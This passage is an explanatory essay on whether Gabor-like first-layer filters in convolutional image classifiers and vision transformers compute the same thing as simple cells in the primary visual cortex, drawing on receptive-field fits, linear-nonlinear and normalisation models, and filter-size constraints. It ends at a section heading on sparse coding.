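# Gabor-like first-layer filters and simple cells: the same computation or only the same linear shape

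## Simple cells, Gabor functions and convolutional filters

Artificial neural networks trained to recognise photographs usually develop two main kinds of filter in their first layer: colour-contrast detectors, and small striped patches that respond to edges and lines at one angle. The striped patches look like the receptive fields of simple cells, a class of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists and engineers describe both with the Gabor function, a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) envelope. Many people take the resemblance as a sign that networks and brains start to process images in the same way. How good a sign it is depends on what simple cells and network filters each do with an image, and how much of that a picture of the weights can capture.

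### From the retina to simple and complex cells

Signals from the light-sensitive cells of the retina pass to retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Many of those fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), part of the thalamus, and LGN cells send fibres to V1. Each neuron on this route has a receptive field, which is the region of the image that affects its firing, together with the sign and strength of each point's effect.

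Ganglion cells and LGN cells have centre-surround receptive fields. An on-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small disc and less when light falls on the ring around it, and an off-centre cell does the opposite. These fields are round, so a bar of light moving across one produces roughly the same response whatever the bar's angle.

The cortex turned out to be different. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from 303 cortical cells in anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. Apart from fibres arriving from the LGN, they found no concentric fields at all. They classed 233 of the cells as simple, on four criteria:

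- The field divides into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions.
- Light adds up within a region, so a large spot has more effect than a small one as long as it stays inside.
- The two kinds of region oppose each other, so light over the whole field does little or nothing.
- A map of the regions lets the experimenter predict the response to other shapes, still or moving.

Hubel and Wiesel qualified the last criterion, writing that prediction was usually possible "in a qualitative way". They also did not say that the summation was linear. Later summaries tend to describe simple cells more mathematically than the 1962 paper did. For example, Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, gives the second criterion as "roughly linear summation".

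The regions of a simple cell's receptive field lie side by side, with straight parallel boundaries. Among the 116 simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel mapped most fully, 40 had a narrow centre with two equal flanks of the opposite sign, 38 had a narrow centre with unequal flanks, 21 had a broad centre between concentrated flanks, and 17 had two regions, one excitatory and one inhibitory. They studied the other 117 mainly with moving stimuli and were less sure of the layout. Straight boundaries have a direction, so the cell has a preferred orientation. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from that orientation usually cut the response greatly or abolished it.

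The remaining 70 cells were complex. A complex cell is also tuned to orientation, but it responds wherever in its field the bar or edge falls. Its field often cannot be mapped with small spots, and when it can, the map does not predict how the cell will respond.

Hubel and Wiesel also suggested how these fields might arise. If several on-centre LGN cells with centres along a straight line all excite one cortical cell, that cell will have a long, narrow excitatory region with inhibitory flanks. A complex cell would arise if several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered positions all excited it. Hubel and Wiesel called both schemes tentative and warned against reading them literally.

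### The Gabor function

In two dimensions the Gabor function is

$$G(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

where $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$ are the image coordinates turned through an angle $\theta$. The exponential is the envelope and the cosine is the grating. Positive values of $G$ stand for excitation and negative values for inhibition. Five parameters set the shape:

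- $\theta$ turns the whole pattern, and so fixes the preferred orientation.
- $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the grating. Each stripe is half a wavelength wide.
- $\varphi$, the phase, slides the stripes under the envelope.
- $\sigma$ is the size of the envelope. For a given wavelength, a larger $\sigma$ lets more stripes show.
- $\gamma$ is the aspect ratio. Below 1, it stretches the field along the stripes.

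Changing the phase $\varphi$ turns one of Hubel and Wiesel's types into another. At $\varphi=0$ the field has an excitatory centre and two equal inhibitory flanks. At 180 degrees the signs swap. At 90 degrees the field is antisymmetric, with one main excitatory region beside one main inhibitory region, so it acts roughly as an edge detector. Phases in between give unequal flanks. The formula also comes close to the balance between excitation and inhibition that makes simple cells ignore diffuse light. When $\sigma$ is half a wavelength, the weights of the $\varphi=0$ field sum to about 0.7% of the sum for the envelope alone.

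The Gabor function comes from communications engineering. In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor proposed one-dimensional signals of this form as elementary units of information, because no other signal is as compact in both time and frequency. In 1980 Marčelja pointed out that the same curves describe a slice through a simple cell's receptive field. In 1985 Daugman showed that the two-dimensional, complex-valued version jointly localizes position, orientation and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per unit of distance) as tightly as is mathematically possible. This gives a reason why a visual system might use Gabor functions, beyond their resemblance to receptive fields, but it doesn't establish how closely they fit measured cells.

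### What a first layer does

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a first-layer filter is a much smaller grid of weights (one grid for each colour channel). The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a fixed output function. In many vision networks that function is rectification (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. The network repeats this across the image with the same weights, and the resulting grid of outputs is the filter's feature map. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) gives the general rule for a network unit as $h=F(b+\sum_i w_ix_i)$, where $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_i$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $F$ the output function.

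A small example shows how much a rectified convolutional unit has in common with a simple cell. Suppose every row of its 3-by-3 filter is −1, 2, −1 and its bias is −1. A vertical line of brightness 1 down the middle of a dark patch gives a sum of 6 and an output of 5. Uniform light gives a sum of 0, which the bias lowers to −1, so the output is 0. The output is also 0 for a horizontal line through the middle, or if the vertical line moves one pixel to the left, onto the negative weights. The unit has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, summation within them, antagonism between them and a preferred orientation, and all its responses can be predicted from its weights.

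### The linear-nonlinear model of a simple cell

Neuroscientists arrived at nearly the same equation from recordings. In the standard account, which Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1999), in *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells*, set out in full, a simple cell takes a weighted sum of the light intensities in its receptive field. The sum can be positive or negative, like the swings of the cell's membrane voltage. A firing rate cannot be negative, and simple cells fire very little at rest, so only the part of the sum above a threshold $T$ appears in the output. For a still image the response is

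$$r=\max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_iI_i-T\right)$$

With $b=-T$, this model is a first-layer unit with ReLU. It is called a linear-nonlinear model because it computes a weighted sum and then applies one fixed output function. This shared form is the best initial reason to think that the two computations are the same. It is a better reason than the filters' appearance because it concerns what happens to the image.

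Modellers use the equivalence routinely. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, a 2025 paper on predicting neurons' responses to images, includes a baseline built from 6,720 Gabor filters. Each simple cell's response in this baseline is the dot product of image and filter, rectified by $\max(0,x)$. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) has a similar bank of model simple cells at four phases, and a second version without rectification. Half the units in the second version are redundant, because a filter at 180 degrees gives exactly the negative of the filter at 0. Trained networks also tend to learn striped filters in pairs of opposite sign.

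Experiments support the linear-nonlinear model. *What simple and complex cells compute* (Carandini, 2006) reviews the classic tests, which Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst carried out on cats in 1978. They measured how strongly a cell responded to drifting gratings of different spatial frequencies, used those responses to predict the receptive field's profile, and found that the prediction agreed with the cell's responses to bars flashed at different positions. They also estimated the threshold, which in one cell was 8 spikes per second, so a receptive-field output of 12 would appear as a firing rate of 4.

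Carandini and colleagues describe a 1979 test by De Valois and colleagues that used checkerboards to distinguish edge detectors from linear filters. The edges in a checkerboard run along its rows and columns, but the strongest gratings that compose it run along the diagonals. An edge detector should therefore respond best when the rows or columns are at its preferred orientation. Simple cells instead responded best when a diagonal was at that orientation, as linear filters should.

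Simple cells and first-layer filters differ even at this stage. A simple cell's weights extend over time as well as space, and many simple cells respond more to one direction of motion than the other, whereas the first layer of an image classifier receives a single still picture. The intensities $I_i$ in the neural version are departures from the current background brightness, divided by that brightness, because the retina adapts to it. Networks more often subtract one average computed over the whole training set. In the 1978 comparison, the experimenters also had to rescale one of the two profiles by an arbitrary factor to make them agree, which would be unnecessary for a truly linear cell.

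### Three things real simple cells do

More generally, the weights predict what a simple cell is selective for much better than they predict how strongly it will respond. Three well-documented properties show this.

Response saturation means that the response levels off at high contrast. In an example from Carandini and colleagues, doubling a grating's contrast from 50% to 100% barely raised the firing rate, whereas a weighted sum would have doubled. The same cell also levelled off for gratings that drove it less well, at firing rates far below its maximum. Saturation therefore depends on the contrast of the stimulus rather than the size of the response, so a model can't reproduce it by capping its output at the neuron's maximum firing rate.

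Contrast-invariant orientation tuning means that the range of orientations a cell responds to stays the same as contrast rises. A threshold should make that range widen. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the best orientation produces a sum of 10 at full contrast. Every orientation that produces at least 40% of the best sum then gets a response. At half contrast the best sum is 5, so an orientation needs 80% of it. This predicted widening is usually called the iceberg effect, because more of an iceberg shows when the water drops (Zhu and Rozell, 2013, *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*). Recordings from cats and ferrets show almost no widening. The evidence is firmest for carnivores and rodents; *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions Explain the Contrast-Response and Tuning Properties of Neurons* notes that contrast invariance may hold less well in primates.

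Contrast-invariant tuning is a weak test on its own. A rectified filter with a bias of exactly zero passes it trivially, since doubling the contrast doubles every response and leaves the shape of the tuning curve unchanged. But such a filter cannot also saturate. No other linear-nonlinear unit can combine saturation with exact invariance either, because the only fixed output functions that preserve the shape of every tuning curve at every contrast are power functions, and a rising power function never levels off. A test that requires both properties is therefore much harder for the model to pass than a test of either alone.

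Cross-orientation suppression means that adding a pattern at right angles to the preferred one lowers the response. A grating at right angles crosses the excitatory and inhibitory regions alike, so its light and dark bars cancel and it adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. The model correctly predicts that this grating alone leaves the cell silent. It also predicts that adding the grating to one at the preferred orientation makes no difference, but the cell fires less. In cat data that Zhu and Rozell cite, the combined pattern evoked on average 11% of the response to the preferred grating alone when that grating had low contrast, and 71% when it had high contrast.

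Carandini and colleagues account for all three with one addition, divisive normalisation: the cell's weighted sum is as before, but the pooled activity of many other cells divides it. For a drifting grating of contrast $c$, their model gives a response proportional to

$$\left(L\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{k^2+c^2}}\right)^n$$

where $L$ is the size of the weighted sum at full contrast, and $k$ and $n$ are constants (for a fixed rate of drift). Orientation enters only through $L$, so contrast rescales the tuning curve without widening it. The fraction levels off as $c$ grows. A second grating adds to the pooled activity, and so to the divisor, even when it adds nothing to $L$. Networks can include a step like this, and Hadji and Wildes count normalisation among the four basic layers of the classical design, but it is no part of the filter. The weights inside $L$ could be a perfect Gabor function with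 or without it.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a first-layer filter and a simple cell "do the same thing" can therefore mean at least three things. The weakest version is that they have the same linear shape, meaning their weights are equal up to scale. A stronger version is that they have the same response function, so their outputs are equal for every image, including high-contrast gratings and crossed gratings. The strongest is that they have the same mechanism, meaning that matching parts produce the output through matching steps. Each version implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

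With normalisation, the shapes can match but the response functions do not. Even if the response functions matched, the mechanism could still be open, as an example from Hubel and Wiesel in 1962 shows. When light on an inhibitory region silences a simple cell, the cause might be direct inhibition of the cell or reduced activity in the LGN cells that excite it. Hubel and Wiesel could not distinguish the two from their recordings, and suspected that both occur. Carandini also separates what the visual system does from how it does it, and gives the example of a simulated cell that sums badly distorted LGN inputs yet still passes the 1978 test of spatial linearity. The linear-nonlinear equation maps pixels directly to a response and leaves out the LGN, which is harmless when describing the response but a serious omission when describing the mechanism. The CORF model, a rival account of simple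 cells, is motivated by this objection.

Comparisons between network units and simple cells often leave unclear whether the claim is about shape, responses or mechanism. Hadji and Wildes write that units in the Neocognitron, an early ancestor of today's convolutional networks, "loosely mimic the processing" in biological simple and complex cells, and that the units corresponding to simple cells "perform operations similar to local convolutions", with ReLU applied to the result. "Processing" and "operations" suggest mechanism, or at least response function, but "loosely" could allow for almost any difference, and the passage doesn't specify which. The claims are also easy to confuse in neuroscience papers. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* opens with "Simple cells exhibit linear spatial summation of visual stimuli", a statement about responses,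 and soon adds that Gabor functions describe their receptive fields well, a statement about shape. A reader who combines the two will conclude that simple cells compute Gabor filters, which goes beyond either statement. Interpretability researchers, who study what individual units in trained networks respond to, commonly call first-layer units Gabor filters and compare units one layer up to complex cells. The weights alone can justify calling a unit a Gabor filter, but comparing units to cells requires evidence about responses, and also about wiring if the comparison is meant as a claim about mechanism.

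## How closely cells and network filters fit the Gabor shape

To test whether a receptive field has the Gabor shape, a researcher measures the field as a grid of numbers and has a computer adjust the Gabor formula until the sum of the squared differences between the two is as small as possible. Of the formula's eight adjustable numbers, five set its shape, two set its position and one sets its overall strength. Papers usually give the remaining error as a fraction of the variance in the measured field, so an error of 0.07 means that the formula fails to account for 7% of the variance.

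Neurophysiologists have fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of real cells since the 1980s. For image classifiers, most of the evidence comes from people looking at pictures of the filters.

### Cat and macaque cells

Jones and Palmer (1987) did the classic test on simple cells in cats. They mapped each receptive field with small spots of light and fitted a Gabor function to it. The errors had no spatial structure and statistically resembled random noise. They also measured how the same cells responded to different orientations and spatial frequencies, and fitted a Gabor function to those responses separately. Most of the parameters from the two fits were highly correlated, as they should be if the cells add up light linearly. Jones and Palmer concluded, fairly modestly, that the Gabor function is a "useful and reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects" of these fields.

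Errors that look like noise are good evidence for a formula, but the evidence is weaker when the map is noisy, because several different formulas could then leave errors that look random. The test shows that the data are consistent with the Gabor function, but not that they support it over the alternatives.

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, did the same for macaques, whose visual system is much closer to ours. He used reverse correlation, showing each cell a rapid, random sequence of gratings with many orientations, spatial frequencies and phases. He then mapped the receptive field by adding the gratings together, each weighted by its effect on the cell. Since the map changes over time, he fitted the Gabor function at the delay where the map was strongest (74 milliseconds after the stimulus in one example).

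Macaque receptive fields are small, so the eyes have to stay very still during measurement. For a cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree, an eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the stripes by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, which left 70 cells. He also left out cells whose phase drifted during the response, most of which were selective for the direction of motion. He called the Gabor function "a reasonable summary" of the remaining cells and showed the errors in a histogram, without giving an average.

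The more interesting result is how much the shapes varied. Ringach described each field by two numbers,

$$n_x=\sigma_xf,\qquad n_y=\sigma_yf$$

where $f$ is the spatial frequency of the fitted grating, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes. A larger $n_x$ means more stripes, and a larger $n_y$ means longer ones relative to their width. Position, orientation, overall size and phase have no effect on either number. The 70 cells lay roughly along a single curve. At one end were round blobs with hardly any preferred orientation, and at the other were fields with several long stripes.

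Half of the cells were within a distance of 0.43 from $n_x=n_y=0$, the point where the shape is a blob. The usual textbook picture of a Gabor function, with a bright centre and two clear dark flanks, has an $n_x$ of about 0.5, so it matches cells in the more striped half of the population.

The Gabor formula can fit blobs because a grating with a very long wavelength is nearly constant under the envelope. For a field with a symmetric centre, the weights add up to $e^{-2\pi^2n_x^2}$ times the sum for the envelope alone. At $n_x=0.5$ this factor is 0.7%, so the cell barely responds to diffuse light. At $n_x=0.25$ it is 29%, and at $n_x=0.1$ it is 82%, which makes the field basically a spot detector. All three are Gabor functions, so a good Gabor fit does not by itself show that a field is striped or tuned to orientation.

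Ringach's simple cells include some with blob-shaped fields, although Hubel and Wiesel had found no concentric fields among their cortical cells. Part of the reason is probably that they defined simple cells differently. Ringach counted a cell as simple if its firing rose and fell strongly as a grating drifted past, and a cell with a single round region can pass that test. Hubel and Wiesel required separate excitatory and inhibitory regions.

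Ringach also found that phases clustered. Most fields were close to either symmetric or antisymmetric (like an edge detector), and the sharply tuned cells tended to be antisymmetric. Every earlier study in cats, including Jones and Palmer's, had found phases spread evenly. Ringach suggested that small eye movements, or methods that collapse the field to one dimension, could have blurred the clusters in some of the earlier data. There may also be a real difference in phase between cats and macaques.

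### Fits from natural images

Cells might respond differently to ordinary scenes than to spots and gratings. In 2024, Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues estimated receptive fields from the responses of cat neurons to photographs (*Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*). They recorded 104 neurons in area 17, the cat's V1, and 64 in the neighbouring area 18. They trained a model of each neuron on 7,500 photographs and tested it on 1,875 others.

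The model is a tiny convolutional network. One filter slides over the image, a rectifier multiplies negative outputs by an adjustable number $\alpha$, and a Gaussian window sums the results. If $\alpha$ is 1, the rectifier does nothing and the model reduces to a single linear filter with an output function, as in the standard account of simple cells. If $\alpha$ is 0 or below, the model's response depends less on the exact position or polarity of an edge, like a complex cell's. The fitted values of $\alpha$ were spread between these cases, with no clear gap between simple and complex cells.

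Nguyen and colleagues then fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of the 151 neurons whose models predicted more than 10% of the variance in their responses. The fits were good on the whole, with median errors of 0.073 in area 17 and 0.091 in area 18, although the worst in area 17 had an error of 0.445. Fit quality was not significantly related to $\alpha$, so Gabor functions described complex cells about as well as simple ones. For a complex cell, though, the Gabor function describes only the linear part of the model, not the rectifier that makes the cell complex.

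Two of their example neurons show how little the Gabor fit can tell us about the rest of the computation. A complex-type cell with long, alternating stripes had a Gabor error of only 0.04, but the full model predicted just 15% of the variance in its responses. A simple-type cell with a roughly centre-surround field, hardly oriented at all, had a higher Gabor error of 0.09, but its model predicted 61%. Noise accounts for much of that gap, because the complex cell responded very differently to repeats of the same images.

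The low errors are also partly due to the method. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the model's filter after its Gaussian window had smoothed it, and a smooth formula matches a smooth field more easily. Their fits to the unsmoothed filters were substantially worse. The smoothing is part of how the model represents a cell, so this doesn't make the Gabor description wrong, but the 0.073 figure reflects the model as well as the cat neurons.

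The studies disagree about how long the fields are relative to their width. In Jones and Palmer's data, most fields in cat area 17 were longer than they were wide. In the 2024 data, also from cat area 17, most fields in the middle of the range were wider than they were long, and the fields with more stripes were scattered. Macaque fields with many stripes were mostly longer than they were wide. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the different stimuli might explain the disagreement. Ringach similarly notes that a spot on the faint edge of a field may not push the cell over its firing threshold, so the map comes out too small. The fields are roughly Gabor-shaped across all these methods, but their exact parameters differ.

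### Other formulas that fit

Stork and Wilson's *Do Gabor functions provide appropriate descriptions of visual cortical receptive fields?* (1990) is the best-known critique of the Gabor model, and *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* summarises its arguments. Stork and Wilson argued that Daugman's proof of optimal compactness applies to complex-valued functions, whereas a single receptive field has only real weights. According to them, the real functions with the optimal property are derivatives of Gaussians. They also argued that in many cases other functions fit the physiological data better than Gabor functions.

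A simple alternative to the Gabor function is the difference of offset Gaussians, which adds a positive Gaussian to one or two negative ones beside it. This gives an excitatory stripe with an inhibitory one on one or both sides, without using a grating. It also suits the view that simple cells add up inputs from a row of LGN cells, since modellers often describe an LGN cell's receptive field as one Gaussian minus a wider one.

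The other main rival is the Gaussian derivative. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one positive and one negative lobe, like an edge detector. The second derivative, with its sign reversed, has a positive centre and two negative flanks. Higher derivatives have more lobes. Lindeberg (2013), in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, derives these functions from requirements on an ideal visual system, without training or recordings. For example, the first stage should be linear, treat all positions alike, and respond in an orderly way when an object moves closer or turns. Smoothing the image should also not create new structure at coarser scales. Lindeberg reports "very good qualitative agreement" with simple cells. This describes how similar the profiles look, without an error rate like those above.

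The antisymmetric Gabor function has a cross-section of $\sin(2\pi fx)\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. As $f$ gets small, $\sin(2\pi fx)$ approaches $2\pi fx$, so the cross-section approaches a multiple of $x\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is the first derivative of a Gaussian up to sign and scale. The Gabor family therefore contains the first derivative as a limiting case, and no measurement could show that the derivative fits better by more than a tiny amount.

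The second derivative is not a limiting case, but it is very close. Its cross-section is

$$(1-x^2)\,e^{-x^2/2}$$

when the Gaussian has a width of 1. A Gabor function with an envelope width of 1.5 and a wavelength of about 4.1 reproduces 99% of it, measured by squared weights. This Gabor function has an $n_x$ of 0.36, well within the range of real cells. The two formulas therefore differ by about 1%, while the median cell in cat area 17 differs from its best Gabor function by about 7%. Measurements like these can't tell the formulas apart for a cell with a centre and two flanks. A good Gabor fit is just as much a good Gaussian-derivative fit.

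Phase offers a better chance of distinguishing Gabor functions from Gaussian derivatives. A single Gaussian derivative is always exactly symmetric or antisymmetric, whereas a Gabor function can have any phase. Single derivatives therefore don't easily explain why phases are spread evenly in cats, but the clusters Ringach found in macaques are what we would expect from them. Neither result is decisive, because adding two derivatives of different orders can produce the phases in between.

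The choice of formula also affects what people infer from orientation tuning curves, which are far more common than maps of a cell's whole field because they are much easier to measure. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* examines what a tuning curve reveals about a field's shape. In the derivative model, tuning depends only on the order of the derivative and on how elongated the field is, whereas the Gabor model has no such direct link between tuning and elongation.

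A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose the envelope is $\kappa$ times as long as it is wide, and the experimenter turns a grating by an angle $\theta$ from the best orientation, choosing the most effective stripe width at each angle. Relative to the best response, a Gaussian derivative of order $m$ then gives

$$\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+\kappa^2\sin^2\theta}}\right)^m$$

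whereas a Gabor function with at least a few visible stripes gives approximately

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2n_x^2\,\kappa^2\sin^2\theta}{\cos^2\theta+\kappa^2\sin^2\theta}\right)$$

The second formula depends on the number of stripes, through $n_x$, as well as on the elongation. If a cell's response falls to half at 27 degrees, its envelope must be twice as long as it is wide if the field is a second derivative, but could be circular, with an $n_x$ of about 0.42, if the field is a Gabor function. So anyone who assumes one formula and infers the elongation from a tuning curve could be wrong by a factor of two, even though both formulas might fit the field's cross-section well.

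### What people find in network filters

AlexNet, which made convolutional image classifiers famous when it won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colour channels. Many are clean stripes at various angles and spatial frequencies, and others are coloured blobs or coloured edges. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on two graphics cards, with 48 of the filters on each. On every run, the filters on one card came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. Pictures of AlexNet's striped filters beside a simple cell's receptive field are probably the most common illustration of the resemblance, but about half of the network's filters would not suit that comparison.

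Most of the 64 first-layer filters in InceptionV1, a Google classifier from 2014, also belong to the two usual families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. They are messier than those in most networks, with irregular stripes and patchy colours, probably because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If this explanation is right, how closely a network's filters resemble Gabor functions depends partly on how well the training went.

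The striped filters nearly always come in pairs of opposite sign, because rectification discards negative sums. Simple cells also come in both polarities, but the usual comparison of shapes hides this. Ringach treated a field and its negative as the same shape when he plotted phases, so his plot would not show it if a network had twice as many filters as distinct shapes.

People made these inventories by sorting filters into families they found useful. The label "Gabor filter" in them is closer to an identification by appearance than to a measurement, so it doesn't imply that a Gabor function fits the filter with an error below 10%.

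Several studies have fitted Gabor functions to learned filters, though mostly in models built to imitate V1, not in image classifiers. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions* describes a simulated pair of eyes that learns to see. The study started each fit from 150 random sets of parameters and accepted it if the squared errors added up to 0.2 or less. When the simulated eyes developed normally, more than 96% of the fields passed, but the limit is quite lenient. If a field's squared weights add up to 1, a fit can pass with a squared error equal to a fifth of that total, well above the median error for cat cells.

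Other studies throw out the bad fits before they compare anything:

- *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* excludes fields that deviate too far from their Gabor fit, and also fields centred too near the edge of the image patch.
- *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* also drops poorly fitted fields, and notes that its fitting procedure is "not very reliable".
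- *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* removes round fields from both the model and the recorded cells before plotting their shapes, because matching a centre-surround field with a Gabor function is an ill-posed problem.

Each of these decisions is reasonable, since the parameters of a bad fit are meaningless and a round field has no orientation. But they also limit what the comparisons can show. *Diversity priors* finds that its remaining fields have $n_x$ and $n_y$ values, and ratios of length to width, quite close to those of Ringach's macaque cells. This is evidence that the Gabor-like part of the model resembles the cells, but it doesn't show whether the model has the right proportion of fields that are not Gabor-like, because the study removed those before the comparison.

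### Filter size and architecture

How Gabor-like a first layer can be depends heavily on the size of its filters, which the designer chooses before training. In the textbook Gabor function, the envelope has a width $\sigma$ of half a wavelength ($n_x=0.5$). Most of the function lies within $2\sigma$ on either side of the centre, so the filter needs to be about two wavelengths wide. A grid of pixels cannot represent a wavelength shorter than two pixels, so a filter must be at least roughly four pixels wide to hold the textbook shape. In practice, it takes a few more pixels to draw the stripes smoothly or at an angle.

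| Network | First-layer filter size (pixels) | Number of filters | Longest wavelength at which the textbook shape fits (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 × 11 | 96 | 5.5 |
| InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 | 64 | 3.5 |
| VGG-16 | 3 × 3 | 64 | 1.5 (too short for the pixel grid) |
| ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches | 16 × 16 | 768 | 8 |

The 3-by-3 filters in VGG-16, another well-known classifier from 2014, are therefore too small for the textbook shape. They can still be oriented, for instance with rows of −1, 2, −1. But each filter has only nine weights per colour channel, and the Gabor formula has eight adjustable numbers, so it can fit many patterns closely. A low error would therefore be weak evidence that a filter is Gabor-shaped. A close fit is much more informative for an 11-by-11 filter, which has 121 weights per channel.

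VGG-16 can build larger striped detectors by stacking layers, since three 3-by-3 layers in a row cover a 7-by-7 area of the image. But the first two layers rectify their outputs before the third computes its weighted sum, so no single grid of weights describes what a third-layer unit does. Any resemblance to a simple cell is therefore in later layers, and a picture of the first-layer weights won't show it.

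Vision transformers, the architecture of many of the largest vision models since 2020, raise a different problem because they apply each first-layer filter at relatively few positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches that don't overlap and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix. Each output is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, so the matrix is a set of first-layer filters, and at 16 by 16 pixels these are large enough to contain stripes. But the network applies each filter only once per patch, which gives 196 positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a convolutional network slides its filters across the image in steps of a few pixels.

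A vision transformer also has no rectification straight after the patch projection. Mixing its 768 filters together would have little effect on the result if the next weights undid the mixing (normalisation makes this not quite exact). In a convolutional network the rectifier acts on each filter's output separately, so such mixing would change what the network computes. An individual filter is therefore less meaningful in a vision transformer than in AlexNet. The 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers showed the principal components of the filters, which are the main patterns from which they are built. Many of these look like waves that fill the patch. Some resemble Gabor functions, but it is less clear what, if anything, they should be compared with in V1.

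The claim that vision networks learn Gabor filters is true of many convolutional networks with fairly large first-layer filters, but it needs qualification for other designs. This matters for the comparison with the brain because a network with 3-by-3 filters can recognise photographs well, so the task doesn't require a first layer of textbook Gabor filters.

### Comparing whole populations

It is better to compare filters and cells as populations, by checking whether both contain similar shapes in similar proportions, because it is easy to find one filter and one cell that look alike.

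Ringach made this comparison for two kinds of learned filter. Independent component analysis finds filters whose outputs on natural images are as statistically independent as possible, and sparse coding finds a way to describe each image with only a few active units. The Gabor function approximately described the filters from both methods, just as it did the macaque cells, so someone comparing only a few examples would have concluded that the filters matched the cells.

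Neither population of filters matched the cells. The filters from independent component analysis were nearly all the same shape, apart from their position, size and orientation. Those from sparse coding varied more, but most still had more stripes than the cells. Neither method produced a significant number of the blob-like, broadly tuned fields common in macaque V1. The only clear agreement was that the sparse-coding filters tended to be antisymmetric, like the sharply tuned cells. Ringach thought it too early to reject the theories behind the methods, because the results might depend on how the images were prepared and on details of the algorithms. *Diversity priors* shows that a later model could come closer, at least among the fields it kept.

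The first-layer filters of image classifiers clearly vary less in size than receptive fields in the visual cortex. All the filters in AlexNet's first layer are 11 pixels wide, and all of InceptionV1's are 7. The pixel grid limits how narrow their stripes can be, and the filter's width limits how wide. The receptive fields that Nguyen and colleagues measured in cat area 17 ranged from 0.54 to 10.05 degrees of visual angle, nearly a factor of 19. Some of this range arises because the fields lay at different distances from the centre of gaze, and fields nearer the centre are smaller. Even so, a brain needs receptive fields of many sizes in its first cortical area, while a convolutional network can detect larger patterns in later layers.

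Another difference is that a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position it samples. V1 has no mechanism for sharing weights this way, and each cell has its own receptive field. It is therefore better to compare a network's 64 or 96 filters with the range of receptive field shapes in V1 than with the number of V1 cells.

Colour is harder to compare, because the best data on cells leave it out. Ringach's fits describe responses to light and dark, and Nguyen and colleagues used black-and-white photographs. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from colour photographs, and a large share of their filters respond to colour contrast. V1 contains cells that compare colours across space, called double-opponent cells, which Lindeberg models with roughly circular fields. These might be the counterparts of the networks' colour blobs, but the published Gabor fits don't show whether such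 cells are as common in V1 as colour filters are in the networks. A comparison that uses only the striped filters also leaves out much of what the network learned.

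## Why training and natural images produce oriented filters

The first-layer weights of a network like AlexNet start as random numbers, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce classification errors. The stripes that appear in them must therefore come from the photographs, the task, the architecture, the training procedure, or some combination of these. The source matters because brains and networks share only some of these factors. Both deal with natural scenes, but animals don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs.

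### The uncertainty argument

The oldest explanation involves no learning at all. A grating has an exact spatial frequency but covers the whole image, so it has no particular position. A single point has an exact position but contains every spatial frequency equally. Filters in between trade one kind of precision for the other, and in one dimension the trade has a limit:

$$\Delta x\,\Delta f\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

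Here $\Delta x$ is the standard deviation of the filter's squared magnitude across space, and $\Delta f$ is the same quantity across spatial frequency. A filter $g(x)$ centred on zero in space and frequency reaches the limit only if its slope is proportional to $-x\,g(x)$ everywhere, which is true only of Gaussians. Multiplying a Gaussian by a complex-valued grating gives a complex Gabor function, which is centred on a different frequency but has the same two spreads. Daugman's 1985 result is the two-dimensional version, in which the product of all four spreads (two in space, two in frequency) is at least $1/(16\pi^2)$.

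The limit is the same for every wavelength and envelope size, so a plain blob and a complex Gabor function with twenty stripes both reach it exactly. The argument therefore can't explain why macaque cells have so few stripes. Stork and Wilson's objection, that real cells have real-valued weights, also applies. An optimum explains a shape only if some process leads to it. Evolution might have favoured low joint uncertainty, but nothing in AlexNet's training explicitly rewards it.

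### Sparse coding

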